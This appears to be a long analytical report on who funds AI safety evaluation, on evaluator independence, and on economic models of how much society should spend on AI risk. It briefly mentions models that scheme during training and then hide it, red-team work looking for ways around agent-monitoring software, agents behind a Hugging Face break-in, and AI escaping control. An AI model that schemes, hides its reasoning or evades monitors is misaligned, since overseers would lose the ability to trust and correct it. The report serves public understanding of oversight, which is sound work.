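Costs are also rising, because harder tests use more computing power and better materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a test in which models had to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million, about as much as Transluce spent in total in 2024.

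Free use of models helps with computing costs but creates another dependence. METR has disclosed that free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is capped because developers grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

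Some evaluators also have personal ties to the companies they evaluate. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and it has disclosed that people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. A rule against all personal ties would leave very few evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they are checking.

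Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had also come under attack for their closeness to effective altruism. Critics therefore suspect the same small circle of people of being both too friendly to AI companies and too eager to slow them down. Publishing methods and raw results would answer both charges better than a declaration of independence, because readers could check the work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

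### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the three had worked on some of OpenAI's best-known safety projects.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. On 8 October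 the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. They said the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes at length from the company's statement, which refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential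 information with an outside safety organisation.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says a public exchange would not be productive. An employee who passes on trade secrets without permission has broken a reasonable rule, even if the recipient is a well-meaning charity. But if the company told Korbak as little as he says, his former colleagues cannot know what they are allowed to share.

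That uncertainty affects evaluators whoever is right. METR needs people inside OpenAI to tell it which records exist and which are worth requesting. Employees who fear for their jobs will volunteer less, and an evaluator may never find out what they left out. A written list of what the company's contacts may share would protect both sides and take very little effort to write.

### Evaluators inside the companies

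In September 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement with Accenture that places staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this itself because it considers the work urgent. It says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. METR and other non-profits are discussing pilots at Anthropic that they would fund themselves.

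Earlier exercises of this kind were shorter. In March METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways around the software that monitors the company's AI agents. On 22 October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, two weeks after the dismissed researchers warned that OpenAI might pull back from METR. OpenAI had evidently not ended all cooperation, although much of the testing may have come before the dismissals. By early December OpenAI had also announced that it would allow embedded evaluators in some form, according to the blogger thezvi.

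Apollo Research argues that outside testing needs this kind of access to mean much, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version of the model. A model might scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, and a test just before release would find nothing. MINT Research describes three levels of access that Apollo has proposed:

- intermediate versions of the model
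- the training data, the tasks set during training and the model's attempts at them
- the developer's own decisions, such as what it changed after seeing a warning sign

At the third level of access, an assessor could check whether a developer had repeatedly retrained a model until its written reasoning looked better without being better. METR and Redwood did not have this access in the Hugging Face case. Their investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents had written to one another from about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not investigate the earlier training.

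Apollo expects the cost to be modest because the assessment would run alongside training and would not delay a release. It intends to do this work itself, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Embedded evaluators who spend months among a company's employees, on a contract the company can end, may also find it harder to write an unwelcome report.

### How much donors give

ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the combined annual budgets of the British and American testing institutes. But the donations also pay for academic research, training and campaigning, so only part of the money funds testing.

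ChinaTalk's estimate is one publication's judgement, and its upper end is more than double its lower end. Known grants offer a rough check. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, up to October, including one grant of $22.7 million. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, which only marginally counts as safety work. Adding METR's $71 million brings the total for the two organisations to $97 million, which is 39% of ChinaTalk's lower figure and 16% of its upper one. Two organisations are unlikely to have received 39% of the field's money, so either their grants cover several years or the lower figure is too low for 2026.

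The total also depends on what counts as safety. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations broadly concerned with AI's effects on people, has promised $500 million over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI* (2026). Counting that money would add an average of $100 million a year, or 40% of ChinaTalk's lower figure.

Coefficient Giving gave Apollo its early funding and had also funded OpenAI, whose models Apollo has tested. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors, but it does name Schmidt Sciences, which belongs to the family of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. METR assesses Google's models. Neither tie shows that a donor influenced a result, but evaluators would find it difficult to raise large sums from rich people with no connection to the technology industry.

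Evaluators will find it harder to avoid donors with a stake in the companies they evaluate. ChinaTalk predicts that giving will pass $1 billion in 2027 because stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will enrich people who care about AI safety. Many of the new donors would owe their fortunes to the companies under evaluation. METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But a former employee might still own shares that would lose value after a damning report, so evaluators may need rules about shareholdings as well as jobs.

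### Who should pay, choose and publish

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" That depends partly on who pays, but a developer can also punish an evaluator by choosing a different one next time, or make a report useless by keeping it secret.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who may publish |
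|---|---|---|---|
| Donations only | Foundations and individuals | The developer, by granting access | The evaluator, often after the developer's review |
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | Left open |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A public body or independent fund | Whatever the law says |
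| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a government list | Whatever the law says |
| Insurance | The developer, partly through its premium | The insurer, or the developer with its approval | Left open, since only the insurer needs the result |
| Inspection bodies like Germany's TÜV | The developer | The developer, from accredited bodies | The certificate may be public and the report private |

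If donors fund an evaluator, developers can't pressure it by withholding payment, but they still control its access to their models. This funding also depends on the enthusiasm of a few rich donors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support testing on the scale it considers necessary. METR's fundraising success in 2026 weakens that argument for METR, but not for evaluators that few donors have heard of.

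Under one proposal, each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the testers. By the proposal's estimate, each company would contribute roughly $10–50 million. Even the smallest contribution would have covered everything METR spent in 2024. But a company that rents its computers has little capital expenditure, so Google could end up paying far more than Anthropic for testing equally dangerous models. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

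Another weakness of a voluntary fund is that a company can leave if it dislikes the fund's choice of tester. A levy would prevent that. Brundage has suggested both pooled funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". He cites financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must.

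Under licensing, developers still choose their tester, but a lax tester can lose its licence. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom designed this licensing model and helped draft the Frontier Act. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill setting up a framework for licensed verifiers and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both. How well licensing works depends largely on how willing the licensing body is to revoke the licence of a firm that large companies like.

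Insurers would have a financial reason to want accurate tests, because they pay when a test misses something. But Fortune (2026) points out that insurers have no trusted outside assessments to base prices on, so independent testing would have to grow before this insurance market could. A single AI failure could also harm customers worldwide at once, whereas an insurer can spread the risk of car accidents across many policies. Koivula and Tlaie think clear liability laws would have to come first, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

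The TÜV model began after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into a system that now covers vehicles and medical devices. The boiler owners had a strong motive to be honest with one another because each shared the cost of the others' accidents. AI developers share some of that motive, because a disaster at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But inspectors could check boilers against known limits of pressure and strength, and no comparable limits exist for AI agents.

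Most of these proposals cover funding in more detail than publication. A pooled fund could choose an excellent tester, but if the report stayed confidential, the public would learn nothing from it. Requiring a public summary of every evaluation, including who limited its scope and how, would help under any of the arrangements.

### Whether testing helps the public

Some people who worry about AI think donors should stop paying for evaluations. The essay *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* argues that evaluators do free testing for rich companies, improve those companies' reputations and get no power in return. Its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and seeks support from the same donors.

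The essay starts from two assumptions in Apollo's plan, that regulations will require independent audits and will require action when an evaluation finds something alarming. It found no such regulation and identified no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. The first assumption has since become partly true, because Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028. The second is still mostly unmet. The White House held back two models in June 2026, but its testing centre appears to have had little influence on at least one of those decisions, and the Frontier Act has not passed.

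The essay's second argument is that if experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, developers should have to show that it is safe. Evaluators instead look for proof of danger, and a model goes on sale unless they find it. AISI says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

Readers of the essay replied that legislators find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist. One compared AI with medicines. In 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker regulation, the US Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that their products work. On this view, evaluators are building the institutions that a stricter law would need. The same reader said evaluators had helped get existing AI laws passed, but gave no evidence for any particular law.

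The reply is persuasive about the long term, but it doesn't answer the complaint that donors subsidise companies in the meantime. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and AVERI took none for the Gemini pilot, though both developers could easily have afforded a fee. But payment would have made the evaluators less independent, and the public received something for the donors' money in both cases. METR published an account of what OpenAI's agents did. AVERI's pilot produced a method that other auditors can reuse, but it gave the public no information about whether Gemini was safe.

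## How much spending the risks would justify

Donors and investors put far more money into AI safety in 2026 than they did a few years earlier, but growth doesn't show whether the total is enough. To judge that, economists estimate what a reduction in risk is worth and compare it with the cost. For AI, the answer depends mainly on the probability of a catastrophe and how far a given sum would reduce it, and nobody knows either number well.

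### Pricing a small risk of death

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This figure adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and doesn't measure the worth of a particular person. Suppose 100,000 drivers would each pay $100 for a road barrier that lowers each driver's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the barrier would prevent one death on average.

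If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000), but the spending would protect decades of remaining life. Spread over 20 years, it would come to $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP per person.

The $100,000 is an upper limit because it applies only if the spending removes the whole risk. Removing only a tenth of the risk would justify $10,000 per person. The method also extrapolates from evidence about small, everyday risks to a much larger one. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death might not pay 1,000 times as much to avoid a 1-in-100 chance.

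Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher spending, even without counting the welfare of future generations. They prefer this approach to arguments based on the far future, which democratic governments can't use because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### Charles Jones's model

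In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies value-of-life reasoning to the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. He considers two ways this could happen. Someone could use AI to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, or people could lose control of a system more intelligent than they are.

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was fairly short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

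His model has a single danger that arrives once, after about ten years. Until then, society spends a fixed share of GDP on reducing it. Jones's risk formula can be written as

remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − e)^(s × T)]

Here f is the fraction of the risk that spending could remove, e is the fraction of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, s is the share of GDP spent each year, and T is the number of years. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, f and e are both one half, and T is 10. Spending a year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP would reduce the risk by less, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%.

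The best share to spend on safety is the one at which the loss from giving up a little more consumption would equal the value of the extra safety. Jones reports the following results.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
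| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Since the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

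Jones's published conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, is more cautious than these averages. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts that amount at more than $310 billion. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

### A problem with the percentages

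The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check because the recommended spending would cost about four times as much as the benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he measures the value of life against one year's consumption instead of ten. The error affects his test for when society should spend nothing, which multiplies e by T and by what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove the removable part of the risk. If the result is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The baseline result is 3, but using the same units on both sides reduces it to 0.3, so the best amount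 would be zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

A higher initial risk restores the case for spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline values unchanged, the corrected equation gives spending of about 8% of GDP. Informed people's estimates of the risk therefore differ enough to move the recommended spending from nothing to more than most countries' defence budgets.

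A break-even calculation avoids most of the model's assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. The table shows the fraction of the risk that each level of spending would have to remove to break even, ignoring interest.

| Annual US spending for ten years | Cost per person | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 5% |
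|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% of GDP (about $9 billion) | $255 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| 0.3% of GDP (about $93 billion) | $2,550 | 26% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% of GDP (about $310 billion) | $8,500 | 85% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

If the risk is 1%, spending $9 billion a year would be worth the cost if it removed about 1/400 of that risk. On Jones's baseline values, it would remove only about 1/1,000, which is too little. But he chose those values for illustration, and under his formula the first billion dollars would reduce the risk barely more than a billion spent after the first trillion. If researchers do the most promising work first, a modest budget will achieve more than the formula implies. Value-of-life reasoning therefore supports a budget of several billion dollars much better than it supports spending 1% of GDP.

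Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He wrote the paper more than a year before Transformer reported the move in June 2026, so he did not write it as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could still have an interest in his later advice, since it has argued for more safety work but would pay any tax on AI chips. Transformer worries more broadly that AI companies are hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them. The economists Anton Korinek and Alex Imas also left academic posts, for Anthropic's institute and Google DeepMind respectively.

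### Other benchmarks

The best-known rule of thumb is that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), by 25 prominent researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They justified it by the scale of the danger and the principle that safety funding should be comparable to funding for capabilities. They noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

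The rule was not based on a calculation of what the money would achieve, so a quarter or a half would have fitted the reasoning about as well. The publication figure is also out of date. By 2026, safety accounted for 8.3% of papers at leading machine-learning conferences, although that count used a different definition. The rule has one practical advantage over a share of GDP, because the amount grows with the activity that creates the risk and each company can work out what it owes.

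*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates that society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to be certain of getting AI's benefits without the catastrophe. This holds even with probabilities that match the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts the danger. Like the $100,000 above, the figure is for a perfect remedy, so it does not show that anyone should spend 10% of consumption on the imperfect ones available.

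In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If customers give up about two months' worth of services while the laboratory develops its most powerful systems, the safety share can rise to nearly 15%. Using more of that safety computing early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan took the 75% starting figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and added the 25% as a lower case. The results depend on these assumptions and are not forecasts.

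### What donors and governments spend now

Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These add up to $740 billion, the top of the $720–740 billion range in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

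ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy gives $250–600 million a year to AI safety, which is 0.03% to 0.08% of the $740 billion that the four companies invest. Adding the roughly $90 million that the British and American testing institutes receive each year keeps the total below 0.1%.

| Safety money | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Four companies' capital expenditure | 0.03–0.08% |
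| Philanthropy and the two institutes | The same | 0.05–0.09% |
| Philanthropy, the two institutes and 2025 investment in safety start-ups | The same | 0.13–0.18% |
| Philanthropy | A tenth of that capital expenditure | 0.3–0.8% |
| Philanthropy | Anthropic's research computing in 2025 | 6–15% |

Capital expenditure is a poor measure of how much companies spend on making AI more capable, because it includes data centres that will serve customers for years and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Research budgets would be a better measure, but the companies do not publish them for AI alone. The table therefore includes the ratio assuming that only a tenth of capital expenditure supports AI research. Philanthropy would still be less than 1% of that amount.

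Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing to train and develop models. Western philanthropy for AI safety equals 6% to 15% of that $4.1 billion, but this compares donations for a whole field with one company's research. Including research spending by OpenAI, Google and Meta would make the ratio much smaller. The choice of denominator can therefore raise the ratio more than a hundredfold.

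Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School forecasts that spending on the AI build-out will average 3.6% of American GDP from 2025 to 2032, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Jones's proposed 1% would be more than a quarter of that, and slightly less than the 1.1% of GDP that the United States spent on highways between 1956 and 1973.

### Safety spending inside the developers

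Figures for philanthropy and public budgets exclude what developers spend on their own safety work, which may be the largest part of the total. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a single week, 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate may be low. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

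The two outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Indian Express reports it as the share of AI-conducted research that was about safety, while EconoTimes reports it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research. The figure is relevant to safety spending only if the Indian Express is right.

Gan's paper allows a rough dollar estimate of the 6%. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing for its stock-market listing. At least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The true amount is probably lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal tasks, but even half that estimate would be comparable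 to everything Western philanthropists give to AI safety.

Salaries would be extra, though they would probably add much less. Stephen McAleese counted about 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025. If each were paid $1 million a year, their salaries would total $40 million a year.

If OpenAI, Google and Meta each spent as much on safety computing as this upper estimate for Anthropic, the total for the four developers, the donors and the institutes would be about $4.5 billion. That is roughly 0.6% of the capital expenditure and at least six times the total without the developers. It is also about half of the $9 billion in the break-even table, so the case for a moderate increase depends a good deal on what developers already spend. The case for spending 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, hardly depends on this, because $4.5 billion is only about 1.5% of that amount.

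For now the calculation relies on figures from one week at one company. Gan gives research shares for OpenAI too, but a current safety share only for Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. That amount was fixed, so if the company's computing doubled four times, it would be only 1.25% of the new total.

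Better figures would require laboratories to keep different accounts. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It produced the 6% figure from best-effort labels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such figures. The September accord between Trump and the six companies sets no amount of computing for safety research.

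Even complete accounts would not show whether a dollar spent inside a developer does as much good as one spent outside. A developer's researchers have the best access to its models, but the company can keep their results secret and choose which problems they study.

### Reasons to doubt that spending is too low

Every estimate above starts from a guessed probability. No AI system has come close to killing everyone, so there is no record from which to calculate one, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting extinction. Jones replies that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a danger, and he told Gilson that even a 1% probability justifies large measures. That is reasonable, but the same argument would justify spending on any catastrophe to which someone assigned a 1% probability. In the break-even table, the reduction needed to justify a given budget is 50 times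 as large for a 0.1% risk as for a 5% one. Research that narrowed the range of probabilities would therefore be a good first use of the money, whether it raised or lowered the estimate.

One can also agree about the danger but doubt that money would reduce it. Bengio and Hinton's group, which wanted a third of research budgets spent on safety, conceded that technical work might not solve the main problems in time. Gan assumes diminishing returns. In his baseline, doubling the computing for safety research raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Bengio and Hinton's group could reply that researchers had done comparatively little work on many of these problems, and that early work on a neglected problem tends to be the most productive.

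Society can also give up output for safety by developing AI more slowly. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost output, not money for laboratories. Among the ways to reduce the risk, Jones's slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medical research. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing used for capability research takes about four months longer than the original 18 months to finish. Customers lose something by waiting, but the delay doesn't require a technical breakthrough.

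The shortage of people is a more immediate limit. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time staff in the field in 2025, so $310 billion a year would be about $280 million per person. No field could spend that much quickly without wasting most of it. Higher pay can attract people from other fields, but it may only move experts from one employer to another. By Transformer's figures, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in economics, philosophy and political science. A university that loses a researcher to a developer has less independent expertise, even though the industry's total spending has risen.

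AI may loosen the limit that scarce staff place on safety research. By Anthropic's measure, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If models can do a similar share of safety research, funders can pay for computing instead of more staff. People would still have to check the results, especially those of research into whether such models can be trusted.

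Some safety work also makes products better. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to control and easier to sell, so developers have a reason to pay for that work, and a subsidy may replace money they would have spent anyway. The same research could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Gan tested 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works and found that uncertainty about whether it also advances capability made choosing a good rule in advance much harder than uncertainty about how productive it is. For donors and governments, the practical answer is to favour work with little commercial value, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or methods of detecting deception, and to make developers pay for the rest.

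A more basic objection is that the severe risks are overstated. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative and want policy to make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. Anthropic's rapid adoption of Claude is some evidence against slow adoption, but AI developers are the organisations most likely to adopt AI quickly, and a hospital or ministry may take far longer.

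*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument in formal steps. The argument is that AI could threaten humanity's existence only by exploiting human frailty, and that there are already independent reasons to reduce that frailty, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover. The paper describes the last step, which is the weakest, as open to debate. Measures that protect people from fraud or manipulation may do little against a system that can break into computer networks, and having a reason to reduce frailty does not guarantee that anyone will reduce it enough.

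If the sceptics are right, the case for spending 1% of GDP fails, because Jones's test puts the best level of spending at zero when the risk is as low as 0.1%. Some of the money, such as Britain's budget for pathogen surveillance and cyber defence, would still be well spent. Spending on methods to control a superintelligent system would be mostly wasted, so justifying it requires stronger evidence that the danger is real.

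### Why governments might have to pay

A company that makes AI safer keeps only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a $1 billion research project would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. Among about 340 million Americans, it would prevent an expected 3,400 deaths, worth $34 billion at $10 million each. If a developer with 5,000 employees counted only their lives, it would value the same project at $500,000. The developer might also improve its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but nearly all the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing.

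Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and nobody can be excluded from it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models comes close, because any developer can use it without paying. Protection from an extinction event fits the definition exactly. Markets supply too little of such goods, which is the standard argument for states funding national defence and basic science.

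Competition adds to the problem. Jones told Gilson that the race between laboratories was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the others to carry on regardless and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it concludes that it should stay in. All of them might prefer a slower pace, but none gains by slowing down alone.

The public-good argument supports collective funding, but general taxpayers need not provide it. Developers create the risk, so governments could charge them for it, as they charge factories for pollution. Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should fund safety research. A 1% levy on the four companies' capital expenditure, much of which goes on these chips, would raise about $7.4 billion a year, at least 12 times what Western donors give.

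A developer that wants more computing for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan finds that capability research is the better source if it uses more than about 64% of the developer's computing, because cutting it then causes little delay. Anthropic may be above that level, judging by its accounts, although the 73% in its filing also includes computing for free users. On those figures, a regulator should ask Anthropic to slow its capability research before rationing customers' computing.

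A market failure does not guarantee that governments will spend well. The White House has restricted models with little apparent regard for its own testers' results, and more money for those testers would not have changed that. Governments also face the developers' problem on a larger scale. A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe protects every other country for free, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

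## What tests and incidents show about the safety work being bought

Spending more on AI safety reduces harm only if it funds work on the right dangers and developers act on the results. Customers mostly pay to protect themselves, and regulators make developers pay to address whatever dangers the rules mention. Work on dangers to everyone else depends more on governments, donors and the developers' own judgement.

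### Who pays for each kind of risk

The last column of the table gives the view of Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025.

| Risk | Who pays | Examples | Bengio and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Chinese developers and the Chinese state | Filing help, content filters, CAICT's tests | Not covered |
| Data leaks | Businesses and government agencies | Lakera's filters at Citi and Dropbox | Privacy left out of the 2026 edition |
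| Bias | Companies that sell or use AI | BSI's audits, test questions for Chinese filings | Left out of the 2026 edition |
| Cyber misuse | Businesses, developers and governments | AI-powered defences, tests by AISI and CAISI | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in attacks |
| Biological misuse | Governments and developers | Britain's £165 million biosecurity initiative, safeguards on new models | Developers could not rule out that models would help novices |
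| Loss of control | Donors, governments and developers | METR's $71 million, AISI's Alignment Project | Systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving |

Other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, cover bias and privacy, so the gaps in the last column don't mean these risks are minor. Chinese officials would probably order the list differently, since their filing standard begins with political content. ChinAI reports that CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive subjects, which they called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also rated 15 Chinese models and classed two as high-risk, but it anonymises most of its results, so customers often can't use them to choose a model.

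Loss of control appears to get the least funding, because no customer can buy protection from a runaway AI system for itself alone. Britain's October 2026 Budget gave the new unit for AI agents that escape their owners' control about a quarter of what it gave biosecurity, although some of AISI's extra money will probably go to the same problem. Small sums were easier to defend in 2025, when no system seemed able to escape human control permanently.

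Biological misuse attracts more public money, but much of Britain's spending would help mainly after a pathogen had begun to spread. It is largely up to developers to stop their models from helping someone make a pathogen. They arrange some outside tests of severe risks. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders examine whether the model could plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks, work alone for long periods and deceive its overseers.

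### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public attempt to compare what developers do about these risks. The institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

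Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they thought best. FLI averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. A C+ requires a score of at least 2.3 and a D- at least 0.7.

| Company | Home | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
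| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
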